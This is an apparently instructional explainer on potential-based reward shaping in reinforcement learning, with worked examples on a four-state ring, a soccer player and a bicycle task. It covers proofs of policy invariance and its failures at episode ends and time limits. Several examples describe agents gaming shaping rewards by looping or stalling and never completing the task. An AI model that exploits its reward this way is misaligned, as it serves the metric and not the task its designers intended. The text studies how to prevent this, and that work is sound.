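Both examples involve a positive reward cycle, a sequence of states that returns to its start and yields a net gain on every lap. Four states are enough to build one. Suppose A, B, C and D form a ring, and the agent can move from A to B, from B to C, from C to D and from D back to A. Every move costs 1. At D the agent has a second option, which is to leave for the goal. That pays 100 and ends the task. (The rewards are those of the small track in Klassen's slides.)

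The best policy is to go to D and leave. A lap of the ring costs 4 and achieves nothing.

The designer now adds a shaping reward of 3 to each of the moves A→B, B→C and C→D, because they bring the agent closer to the exit. The move D→A takes it away from the exit and gets no shaping reward. Each of the first three moves now gives a total reward of 2 and D→A still gives −1, so a lap gives 5. Without discounting, 20 laps give as much reward as the goal, and an agent with unlimited time gets the most reward by never leaving.

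With discounting, the answer depends on γ. Take an agent at D with γ = 0.99. If it leaves at once, it gets 100. If it goes round once more, it pays 1 and then earns 2 three times, which comes to 4.88 after discounting. It is then back at D, where the 100 is still available but is worth only 96.06 from the point of view of the start of the lap. The total is 100.94, so the extra lap is worth taking. The agent faces the same choice at the end of that lap and of every later one, so it never leaves. Circling forever has a return of

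4.88 ÷ (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 124

At γ = 0.98, a lap earns 4.76, but the delay reduces the value of the goal by 7.76. Circling forever is worth only about 61, so the agent goes to the goal, which is worth 100. Above a γ of about 0.988, looping is the better choice. A designer who raised γ past that point to make learning faster could therefore make the agent loop without changing the rewards.

Whether the agent leaves also depends on the size of the bonus. At γ = 0.99, it still leaves if the bonus is 2.6 per move, but not if it is 2.7. A designer could therefore avoid the problem by keeping the bonus small enough, and the limit is easy to calculate for this ring. This isn't practical in a soccer simulator, where the designer would have to find every loop the player could run and calculate the reward from each one.

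### People reward loops without noticing

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues found that most people give rewards of this kind. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. Each person watched 24 separate moves, covering every possible step on the map, and responded to each on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, coded as −1 to 1.

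Ho and colleagues then added up the responses along a six-step loop that took the dog up the path and back through the garden to where it started. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the average was 1.20. A dog that cared enough about future treats would do better to keep walking this loop than to go into the house. Seventeen people tended to reward any step that stayed on the path, including steps away from the house, so a dog could collect treats even more easily by walking back and forth.

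The participants did expect dogs to care about more than the next treat. When Ho and colleagues asked, 92% said that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises. Their explanation is that people use praise to tell the learner that its last action was correct, and don't think of it as something the learner will try to accumulate. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. On the last day, 24 of them still gave a net reward for the loop, although the rewards for correct steps had shrunk by then.

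The +3 bonus on the ring is a reasonable way to tell the agent that moving from C to D is correct. But a reinforcement learning agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, and D→A takes it back, at little loss, to where it can earn the bonuses again.

### Paying for progress and ignoring retreat

The bonus on the ring follows a general rule. A, B, C and D have scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the agent earns a bonus whenever its score rises but loses nothing when it falls. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, prove that every loop then earns a net bonus unless the score stays constant throughout. The agent ends a loop with the score it started with, so its total rise equals its total fall, but only the rise affects its reward. The rises add up to 9 per loop on the ring and 2r metres per lap on the bicycle's circle of radius r.

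The later bicycle experiments couldn't isolate the effect of the missing penalty. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiment comes close, though it used a grid instead of a bicycle. Their agents could see only nearby squares and had to cross a small room to the opposite corner, through the only opening in a wall or a line of lava. Some agents received a bonus for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Others received a potential-based reward built from the same distance, which also penalized moving away. Both groups used the same learning algorithm and settings.

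With the one-sided bonus, none of 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents went in loops in nearly every test. With the potential-based reward, all ten runs in the room with the wall learned it, as did seven of ten in the room with lava. The penalty for retreat is by far the largest difference between the two rewards, though they also differ slightly in how they treat discounting and the final step. In episodes where the agent ran out of time, it collected 11 or more in one-sided bonuses, compared with at most 2.5 under the potential-based reward.

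In this task, looping also made sense as a way to maximize reward. An agent that steps back and forth between two squares needs six actions per round trip, because it has to turn around twice. Each trip earns a bonus of at most 0.118, so with γ = 0.99 the return is at most about

0.118 ÷ (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

Reaching the goal gives a reward of less than 1, plus bonuses totaling 1 for the approach, and discounting reduces both. The looping agents therefore gave up little or no reward, but the bicycle agent would have received more by riding straight if its γ was 0.99 per hundredth of a second.

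### Giving each state a height

A potential function, Φ, gives each state a number, usually a guess at how good the state is. In potential-based shaping, the shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ with action a is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, suggests thinking of the potential as a landscape over the states, where the agent earns reward for going uphill and loses it for going downhill. A hiker who returns to the car park has climbed exactly as far as they descended, whichever way they went. (The note first appeared in 2003, and 2011 is the year of its online copy.) Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs* that the name "potential" comes from physics. In a conservative force field, such as gravity, the energy needed to move something depends on where it starts and ends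 but not on the route.

On the ring, let Φ be 0, 3, 6 and 9 for A, B, C and D, and 0 for the goal. We can ignore discounting for now by setting γ = 1. The moves A→B, B→C and C→D each raise Φ by 3, so they earn the same bonus as before. The move D→A lowers Φ from 9 to 0, which adds −9 to the usual reward of −1. A lap therefore earns 2 + 2 + 2 − 10 = −4, the same as before the designer added any bonuses.

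Moving from D to the goal also lowers the potential from 9 to 0, so the agent receives 91 instead of 100. This deduction doesn't affect the agent's choice at D, because it loses 9 whichever way it goes.

### Why the formula contains γ

With discounting, height differences alone no longer cancel. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its first three shaping rewards, discounted back to the start, are

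γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term in each line cancels the last term in the line below. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is called a telescoping sum, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that many later works on shaping use the same trick. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This step requires Φ to be bounded, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Otherwise, Φ could grow faster than γᵀ shrinks. This can't happen with a finite number of states.

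The agent can't do anything about −Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. Here are the returns from D on the ring with γ = 0.99:

| What the agent does at D | Base reward only | With the +3 bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at once | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Goes round once, then leaves | 92.1 | 100.9 | 83.1 |
| Circles forever | −100 | 123.9 | −109 |

The potential lowers all three returns by Φ(D) = 9, so their order doesn't change. The +3 bonus reverses the order, so the worst thing the agent could do in the original task becomes the best.

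If the designer forgets γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the first step adds Φ(s₁) but the second, after discounting, subtracts only γΦ(s₁), leaving (1 − γ)Φ(s₁). The same happens at every later state. In effect, the agent receives a small extra reward for the time it spends at high potential.

On the ring, a lap from A now has a discounted shaping reward of 3 + 2.97 + 2.94 − 8.73, or about 0.18, because the gains come first and the loss comes last. That is small compared with the penalty for the moves, but it grows with the potentials. If we multiply them all by 50, so that D's potential is 450, circling forever from A is again better than going to D and leaving, with a value of about 125 against about 103. With γ back in the formula, circling is worth −100 and leaving through D is worth 94, whatever we multiply the potentials by.

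Parr remarks that people sometimes skip the discount in practice. Lagoudakis and Parr did so on the bicycle task in *Model-Free Least Squares Policy Iteration*. They rewarded each step with a hundredth of the net change in distance to the goal, in metres, and most of their successful policies reached the goal in about 1 kilometre. Skipping the discount was fairly harmless there because the potential was based on distance and highest at the goal, so the agent got the most extra reward by going there. On the enlarged ring, by contrast, the goal had a lower potential than B, C and D. Some of the bicycle routes they plotted curve back at the end for a second pass through the goal, which is consistent with a reward for being near it.

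Lagoudakis and Parr said they were somewhat uneasy about how much shaping they had needed, including another reward related to the bicycle's tilt. To check that the shaping hadn't made the problem trivial, they tried a discount factor of 0, which counts only the next reward, and the bicycle crashed immediately every time.

### A lap can still earn shaping reward

Wiewiora writes that under potential-based shaping no cycle of states yields a net benefit. With discounting, that needs some care. According to the telescoping sum, a lap of L steps that starts and ends at s₀ has a discounted shaping reward of

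(γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀)

which is positive whenever Φ(s₀) is negative. Negative potentials are common, because minus the distance to the goal is an obvious choice. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that an agent with such a potential earns a little at every step even if it only turns on the spot or bumps into a wall.

If we lower the ring's four potentials by 9, to −9, −6, −3 and 0, and keep the goal's at 0, then at γ = 0.99 an agent starting at A earns about 0.35 in shaping reward for one lap and 9 for circling forever. It also earns 9 if it goes to D and leaves, because both sums equal −Φ(A). Circling therefore earns no extra shaping reward, and each move still brings a reward of −1.

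Bahrpeyma states the point more exactly than Wiewiora, saying that a cycle may carry shaping reward but no policy can raise its return by looping. So we have to compare a loop's reward with what the agent would earn elsewhere in the same time, not just check whether the loop earns something. Jenner and colleagues need a similar qualification for their comparison with physics. With discounting, two routes between the same two states give the same total shaping reward only if they have the same number of steps.

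### The proof

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Klassen's slides prove both directions by rearranging one equation.

Let Q*(s, a) be the Q-value of action a in state s when the agent acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

R is the base reward, E is the average over the states s′ that may come next, and "max" is the highest value over the next actions a′. The value of an action is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best next action.

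Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

We can move Φ(s′) inside the max because it is the same for every next action. The two terms after R are exactly F. If we write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

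This is the Bellman equation for the task with the shaping reward added. When γ is below 1, only one table of values can satisfy it, because the largest gap between any two solutions could be no more than γ times itself and so must be zero. Q̂ therefore gives the optimal Q-values of the shaped task.

A worked solution from a Stanford University course gives the last step. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Because Φ depends only on the state, shaping lowers the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the same action still has the highest Q-value. The set of optimal policies therefore stays the same, which is called policy invariance. If shaping subtracted a different amount for each action, another action could have the highest Q-value.

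At D, with γ = 0.99, leaving has a Q-value of 100, and going on to A has a Q-value of 92.1 if the agent leaves the next time it reaches D. With the potential, these values are 91 and 83.1.

The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to know how the simulator or the robot behaves. Φ doesn't have to be a good guess either. If A had the highest potential and D the lowest, the shaping reward would discourage every step towards the exit. The best policy would still be to go to D and leave, though the agent might take longer to find it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other form of added reward is sure to leave the best policy unchanged.

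### Policies that fall short of the best

A learning agent seldom ends up with an exactly optimal policy, so a guarantee about optimal policies alone would be of limited use. Fortunately the telescoping sum applies to any path, whether or not the agent chose it well. Whatever policy π the agent follows, its expected return from s changes by the same amount:

V^π(s) with shaping = V^π(s) without shaping − Φ(s)

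Here V^π(s) is the expected return from s under π. When we compare two policies from the same starting state, the −Φ(s) cancels, so the gap between them is the same in both tasks. An agent that gets within 2 points of the best possible return in the shaped task is therefore also within 2 points of the best in the original task. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* make the same observation and add that shaping leaves the advantage function unchanged. The advantage of an action in s is the expected return from taking it and then following π, minus V^π(s).

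There is no such protection with the +3 bonus. The best shaped return at D is 123.9, and an agent can come within a point of it only by circling for a very long time, which means doing almost as badly as possible in the original task.

The same reasoning covers agents that can't see the whole state. The proof with the Bellman equation assumes that the policy can depend on everything in the state, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the telescoping sum holds for every trajectory. The gap between two policies that see only part of the state therefore stays the same. This applies to the bicycle agent, which knew the direction of the goal but not its distance. A designer could still calculate a potential from the distance and give the agent the resulting reward.

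### Tasks without discounting

When γ is 1, γᵀ no longer shrinks, so the potential of the last state remains in the sum. Klassen lists two conditions that deal with this. The task must have an end state that the agent can't leave and in which it earns no further reward. Every policy must also reach that end state with probability 1 from every starting state.

If the end state also has a potential of 0, the values shift by exactly −Φ(s), as before. In Klassen's own example the goal has a potential of 9, the same as the state before it, so the last move carries no charge. The values then shift by 9 − Φ(s). That is still the same for every policy, because they all finish in the same place. (Tasks that can stop elsewhere, for example at a time limit, need more care.)

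The ring without discounting breaks the second condition, because an agent that always goes from D to A never reaches the goal. The sum for any finite number of laps is still correct. But circling forever at −4 a lap has a return of minus infinity, and the step in the proof that rules out a second table of values no longer works. One remedy is to give every move a 1% chance of ending the task. Then even an agent that circles will eventually stop, and a reward one step further away is 1% less likely to arrive, which has the same effect on its expected value as a γ of 0.99.

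### The soccer player with a potential

Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the soccer player's trick as touching and "untouching" the ball, so the player toggles between two states, the smallest possible ring. Suppose the state with contact has a potential of 0.1 and the state without contact has a potential of 0. We keep the earlier invented numbers of one move every tenth of a second and a γ of 0.99 per move.

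When the player makes contact, it receives 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099. When it loses contact on the next move, it receives −0.1, which is worth −0.099 after one step of discounting, so the two rewards cancel exactly. Vibrating forever therefore has a return of 0, compared with about 5 under the plain reward of 0.1 per touch.

Holding on to the ball doesn't help either. Each further move in contact adds (0.99 − 1) × 0.1, or −0.001, to the player's reward, and over an unlimited time these small penalties, once discounted, also add up to 0.099. The player gets a bonus when it first reaches the ball, then gives it back whether it shoots, loses the ball or keeps it. Shooting subtracts 0.1 at that moment, but if the shot goes in, the player earns the goal's reward of 1. Only that reward still makes one policy better than another.

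Ng, Harada and Russell's abstract also mentions potentials based on subgoals. For the soccer player, the potential could rise after the first touch and stay up until play restarts, so the player would get no penalty for losing contact and no extra reward for touching the ball again. The state would then have to record whether the player had already touched the ball.

### The bicycle with a potential

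For the bicycle, the natural potential is minus the distance to the goal. With discounting, the reward for a step that takes the bicycle from a distance d to a distance d′ has two parts:

F = (d − d′) + (1 − γ)d′

The first part is progress toward the goal. The second is the bonus that an agent with a negative potential receives at every step, which is large here. If γ is 0.99 per hundredth of a second, as in the balancing task, and the goal is 1,000 metres away, the bonus equals the reward for about 10 metres of progress per step. The bicycle can get at most 0.028 metres closer in one step.

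An agent that circles near the start and one that rides straight to the goal therefore both collect about 1,000 metres of discounted credit, as the theorem implies, because they start at the same potential. Only the base reward for arriving can separate them, and at this γ the goal is so far away that the reward is discounted to almost nothing. The base task gives the agent practically no reason to head for the goal, and adding a potential doesn't change that. The difference in progress could still guide an agent early on, while its estimates are poor, but once they are accurate, riding towards the goal and riding away from it have almost the same Q-value.

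A more far-sighted agent would do better. With γ at 0.99999 per step, the goal's value discounted back to the start is still about 70% of its full value. The second part of the reward falls to about 0.01 metres per step, less than half what the bicycle can gain by riding in the right direction.

Lagoudakis and Parr, like Ng and Jordan, rewarded plain progress instead. With this reward, an agent that looks only a second or so ahead still earns more by approaching the goal than by turning away. The reward changes the task slightly by making nearness to the goal valuable in itself, so the theorem doesn't cover it. That change was probably useful for an agent riding a bicycle and looking only a short way ahead.

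## Is a potential difference the only safe form of extra reward?

A potential difference is the only safe form for a designer who knows nothing about the task beyond its states, actions and discount factor. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automatic feature selection, restates this half of the 1999 theorem exactly. If no potential function produces the shaping reward F, then there are transition probabilities and a base reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original. F may still be harmless in the task the designer has in mind, so Ng, Harada and Russell wrote that other changes may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process).

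### A task that reverses the order

Suppose an agent in state 1 can end the task immediately, or go to state 2 and end it from there. The designer gives a shaping reward of 3 for moving from state 1 to state 2 and nothing for the other two moves. There is no discounting.

No potential function gives these rewards. The moves 1→end and 2→end give no extra reward, so both states would need the same potential as the end state, and then 1→2 would have to give no extra reward either.

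Now let the base reward be −1.5 for 1→2 and 0 for everything else. Ending at once is worth 0 and the detour is worth −1.5, so the agent should end at once. With the shaping reward, the detour is worth −1.5 + 3 = 1.5 and ending at once is still worth 0, so the agent prefers the detour.

The same construction works for any F that isn't a potential difference. Assume that F pays nothing once the task is over, and give the end state a potential of 0. A potential difference would then pay −Φ(s) for moving from s straight to the end, so the only candidate for Φ(s) is minus whatever F pays for that move. If F isn't a potential difference, the candidate must fail on some other move, s→s′. The amount by which it fails is

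Δ = F(s→s′) + γF(s′→end) − F(s→end)

which is the extra reward for the detour through s′ minus the extra reward for ending at once. In the example, Δ is 3. We build a task in which the agent at s has exactly these two options, and set the base reward to −Δ/2 for s→s′ and 0 elsewhere. The detour is then worth −Δ/2 more than ending in the original task and Δ/2 more in the shaped task. Whether Δ is positive or negative, the order reverses.

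F might also give different rewards for two actions that make the same move. In that case, we offer the agent those two actions and use the base reward to cancel half the difference.

### What a designer would have to know

In the example, let x be the base reward for 1→2. The detour is better in the original task if x is above 0, and in the shaped task if x is above −3. A designer who knows that x is −5 can therefore add the bonus of 3 without harm. The bonus changes the set of optimal policies only if x is from −3 to 0, inclusive.

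Knowing the dynamics alone often isn't enough to make more kinds of extra reward safe. The question arises because Harutyunyan and colleagues qualify the necessity claim with a footnote, "Given no knowledge of the MDP dynamics", and designers usually have some. On a grid, for instance, the agent can't jump from the far corner to the goal, whereas the construction above assumes that it can end the task from both s and s′.

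Jenner and colleagues proved that partial knowledge of the environment often doesn't make any other extra rewards safe. They consider a designer who knows that certain moves are impossible but is unsure about the rest, such as where the walls are or how much noise there is. Potential differences are still the only safe extra rewards if, wherever a state could lead to two different next states, the designer can't rule out that the agent has separate actions for reaching them. Jenner and colleagues call this condition "distinguishing actions".

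A fully known grid without noise meets this condition, and there the result has a short proof. If F is safe for every base reward, it must be safe when the base reward is −F. The shaped reward is then 0 everywhere, so every policy is optimal in the shaped task. Every policy must therefore also be optimal under −F, which means that all policies collect the same total extra reward, V(s), from any state s. The extra reward for a move from s to s′ must then be V(s) − γV(s′), which is a potential difference with Φ = −V.

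So on such a grid, the designer must also know something about the base reward to use any other form safely. The designer often knows the base reward, having written it, but working out which policies it makes optimal is hard.

When an action's outcome is random, a designer has a little more freedom in choosing extra rewards. Suppose a robot's "forward" action works 80% of the time and its wheels slip the other 20%. An extra reward of 1 when it moves and −4 when it slips averages 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the Q-values stay the same. If the wheels slip only 10% of the time, the same rule adds an average of 0.5 each time the robot tries to move forward.

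### Every change that keeps the optimal policies

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of harmless changes to the reward for a known task. They were studying the reverse problem of inferring a reward from behaviour, and wanted to know which rewards a program could never tell apart.

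Take a base reward R₁ and any other reward R₂. The two have the same optimal policies if and only if some function Ψ gives each state a number such that, for every state s and action a,

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under R₁. Ψ is the value of each state under the new reward. The actions that were best before must reach that value, and every other action must fall short of it. It doesn't matter by how much.

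In the ring from the previous section, a bonus can pass the test without being a potential difference. At D, with γ = 0.99, going round once more is worth 92.1 and leaving is worth 100, a gap of 7.9 that potential-based shaping doesn't change. A one-sided bonus of 2.6 per move makes every lap earn a net reward, but it passes the test because leaving is still better by about 0.24.

Passing the test by 0.24 may not help a learning agent much, because its estimates are never exact. Skalse and colleagues also looked at agents that choose each action with a probability that falls exponentially with its shortfall from the best action. With the scale of that rule set to 1, such an agent at D goes round again about 0.04% of the time in the original task and about 44% of the time with the bonus of 2.6. Skalse and colleagues proved that only two kinds of change leave such an agent's behaviour as it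 was, even in a known task: potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward, as with the slipping robot. Doubling all the rewards fails this stricter test because it makes the agent choose the best action more often, even though it keeps the optimal policies.

The full characterisation doesn't much help someone choose a shaping reward, because its condition is stated in terms of the optimal actions, and a designer who already knew those wouldn't need shaping.

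### Potentials for actions and for moments in time

Later researchers mostly kept the potential difference and let the potential depend on more than the state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) gave a potential to each pair of state and action, so that a designer could recommend an action directly:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The sum telescopes as before, but it leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. Suppose the designer recommends leaving at D by assigning a potential of 9 to leaving and 0 to going on. The Q-values in the shaped task are then 91 for leaving and 92.1 for going on, so an agent that picks the higher one circles, against the designer's advice. To choose correctly, it has to add each action's potential back before comparing them, which restores the original 100 and 92.1. State-action potentials therefore preserve the optimal policy only if the agent also changes how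 it chooses, so a designer who can set only the rewards can't rely on them.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) let the potential change while the agent learns. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where t and t + 1 are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The agent is credited with the potential of s′ on arrival and pays back the same number when it leaves, so the terms still cancel, and what remains doesn't depend on the action. If the designer credited 5 on arrival, lowered the potential to 4 and then charged only 4, the agent would gain about 1 on each visit. With the correct pairing, the order of the policies from a given starting state stays the same. In games with several learners, the Nash equilibria (combinations of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone) also stay the same.

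Bahrpeyma adds a restriction. The guarantee covers the original task if the potential depends only on time, but if it depends on the agent's own estimates, the guarantee applies to a much larger process that includes the learner's state. Policy invariance in the original task doesn't follow in that case.

### Turning any advice into a potential

People often find it easier to say "go right or down" than to put a number on every state, but writing such advice as a potential can cancel its effect. In an example from Harutyunyan and colleagues, an expert recommends the same action in two neighbouring states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. Without discounting, an agent that follows the advice from one state to the next earns an extra reward of 1 − 1 = 0.

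In 2015 they proposed a way to start from any reward R† that expresses the advice. Alongside its Q-values, the agent learns a second table, Φ, by the same method but from the negated advice, −R†. The current entries of Φ serve as a potential that depends on state, action and time. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies its own Bellman equation, which on average gives

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

and therefore γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The shaping reward is, on average, exactly what the expert wanted to pay. They also argued that the shaped Q-values differ from the original ones only by the initial table, Φ₀. If Φ starts at zero, the agent wouldn't have to add anything back.

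This claim is false. If the agent receives R† on average, it faces the same combined reward as an agent that gets the advice as a plain bonus, and a plain bonus can reward the agent for going in loops. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof. The two sets of Q-values differ by the current table Φₜ, not the initial one, so the original formula holds only for the first state and action of the run.

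Harutyunyan, the lead author of the 2015 paper, also co-wrote the correction. The earlier experiments missed the problem because they used good advice. On the 20-by-20 grid, the converted advice sped up learning over 100 episodes, while the plain bonus led the agent into a loop. Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the speed-up. By the argument above, the converted advice should eventually lead to the same loop, so perhaps Φ had not settled within the 100 episodes.

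Behboudian and colleagues exposed the flaw using a grid of four squares and an expert who rewarded every move away from the goal. A policy-invariant method should recover from such advice, but the 2015 method never settled on the optimal policy, even when the agent began by exploring on half its moves. Adding back Φₜ fixed this, but the corrected agent then learned more slowly with good advice than an agent with no advice. Rewarding the right actions makes their entries in Φ increasingly negative, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one it used to calculate the earlier rewards. This biases the agent against the actions the expert recommends.

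Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the base reward only, learns Φ from the negated advice as before, and picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over a set number of episodes, after which the advice has no influence. PIES found the optimal policy on the small grid despite the bad advice, and good advice sped up learning on the larger grid and in a pole-balancing task.

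The guarantee is sound but rather weak, since any advice is harmless once the agent stops using it and has trained enough afterwards to correct what it picked up. On the small grid, it worked best to phase out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. Behboudian and colleagues chose these settings knowing whether the advice was good or bad, which someone with advice of unknown quality couldn't do.

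### Using what the agent has learned about the task

Exploration bonuses are a harder case because they reward an agent for reaching states that are new to it. The bonus for the same move shrinks each time, so no fixed potential over states can describe it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on any variables, provided that the term left after telescoping doesn't depend on the agent's action. The resulting method gives the agent its bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all at the last step.

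The final penalty must be larger than the bonuses it cancels, because later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty of about 23,000 at the end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards and long episodes. The agent never scored a point. Cancelling each bonus one step later worked better, but still worse than leaving the bonuses uncorrected.

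The ADOPS method doesn't require the bonuses to cancel. The agent keeps separate estimates of the base reward and the bonuses it can expect. If an action looks worse than the current policy on base reward alone, but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS cuts the bonus until the action looks just worse again. It raises the bonus in the opposite case and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

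In the two-state example with a base reward of −1.5, ADOPS would cut the bonus of 3 to just under 1.5. With a base reward of −5, it would leave the bonus at 3. A potential difference would have to subtract the 3 on the next move in both cases. Forbes and colleagues prove that some safe extra rewards can't be written as potential differences, even with their broader definition of a potential. This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, because the correction depends on what the agent has learned about the particular task.

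That is also its weak point. The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate. It also assumes that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy when changing the action in a single state would give a clearly preferable policy. Estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases the correction in gradually. Over 20 runs, it scored significantly higher than the uncorrected bonuses (p = 0.038). The basic version also scored higher on average, but they report no significant difference. PIES did well at first, then declined as its bonuses approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

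Lidayan and colleagues (2025), whose results Bahrpeyma summarises, treat what the agent knows as part of the state. The problem is then to learn well over a range of possible tasks, and an extra reward is safe if the best learning procedure remains the best. They proved that an extra reward is again safe if and only if it is a potential difference, here with a potential that depends on the agent's entire history. For an agent learning a single task, they proved the weaker result that if the potential is bounded and only rises during training, the agent's optimal policy in the shaped task eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best return in the original task.

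## When does the guarantee fail?

An agent can still learn the wrong policy when its shaping reward is potential-based. This can happen if episodes end in states with different potentials, if the shaping reward and the learner use different discount factors, or if the base reward is wrong. When several agents learn together, shaping doesn't change the equilibria, but the agents may settle on a worse one.

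### Episodes that end at a high potential

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards telescope to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term goes to zero in an endless task, but it remains when an episode ends, and the agent can influence it by choosing its final state.

Suppose a robot has to press a button at the end of a corridor. The potential rises from 0 at the start to 5 in front of the button. Pressing the button gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode in a state with potential 0. If the time limit comes first, the episode ends wherever the robot is, with no base reward. Without discounting, pressing the button has a shaped return of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Standing in front of it until time runs out has a shaped return of 0 + 5 − 0 = 5, so the best shaped policy is to stall. This happens because the designer set the potential to 0 for episodes that end at the goal but forgot to do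 the same for those that end at the time limit.

Discounting reduces the problem if the step limit is long. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes the leftover term as a bias from cutting an infinite horizon to a finite one. With γ = 0.99 and a button 20 steps away, pressing it is worth 0.83 and stalling until the limit T is worth 5 × 0.99ᵀ. The robot stalls if the limit is below 180 steps, but at 1,000 steps stalling is worth only 0.0002.

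Different goals can cause the same trouble without any time limit. Grześ (2010), in *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, gives an undiscounted example in which an agent at potential 0 chooses between two goals. One pays nothing and has a potential of 1,000, while the other pays 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped values are 1,000 and 110, so the agent picks the worthless goal. (*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* credits Eck and colleagues with first noticing the problem with episodes in 2016, but this example is six years older.)

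As a remedy, Grześ suggests in his thesis giving no shaping reward for the move into a goal. That works in the example, where the agent starts right next to both goals at potential 0, but not in general. If each goal has an extra state in front of it, with potentials of 1,000 and 10, the agent receives those amounts one step earlier. They are never subtracted, because the last move carries no shaping reward, so the totals are again 1,000 and 110.

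A better rule, from Grześ's 2017 analysis of episodic tasks, is to give every ending a potential of 0. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) restates it. Under this rule, the shaping reward on the last move subtracts whatever potential the agent still holds. In the extended example, it subtracts 1,000 and 10, leaving the original values of 0 and 100. The robot in the corridor loses its 5 when time runs out, so pressing the button is worth 1 and stalling is worth 0. Bahrpeyma warns that if the agent learns its potential during training, the designer has to set the zero explicitly, because learning won't necessarily produce it.

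With discounting, giving all terminal states the same potential isn't enough to preserve the optimal policy. If that potential is −10 and γ is 0.99, ending after T steps adds −10 × 0.99ᵀ to the return. The agent can shrink this penalty by delaying the end of the episode, and a goal with a reward of 1 is no longer worth reaching.

The zero rule can make individual rewards look odd. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes an office robot that has to bring coffee without breaking any decorations. In the example, γ is 0.9 and the shaping rewards correspond to a potential of −0.9 before the robot has the coffee and −1 afterwards. Breaking a decoration ends the episode at potential 0, so it earns a shaping reward of 0.9 if the robot doesn't have the coffee yet and 1.0 if it does. But the shaping rewards add up to the same discounted total of 0.9 from the start however the episode ends, and only a successful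 delivery also earns the base reward.

### Time limits that are only for training

Some time limits belong to the task, like the end of a soccer match. Others exist only because the programmer wants to restart the simulator, and the task would otherwise continue. When the second kind of limit ends a run, many learners add their current estimate of the last state's value to stand for the rewards they would have received later.

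The zero rule is wrong for these learners because they estimate values for the shaped task, which are already lower by Φ. Suppose an undiscounted move with no base reward takes the agent from a state with potential 4 to one with potential 5, and then time runs out. The agent could have earned 10 from the new state by continuing, so the learner's estimate for that state, once accurate, is 10 − 5 = 5. The move therefore has a value of (5 − 4) + 5 = 6, which is the original 10 minus the 4 that shaping should subtract. If the designer sets the last potential to 0, the value is (0 − 4) + 5 = 1, because this subtracts the potential of 5 twice.

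| What the time limit means | Correct shaped value | Last potential kept at 5 | Last potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is over and nothing follows | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| Only the training episode stops | 6 | 6 | 1 |

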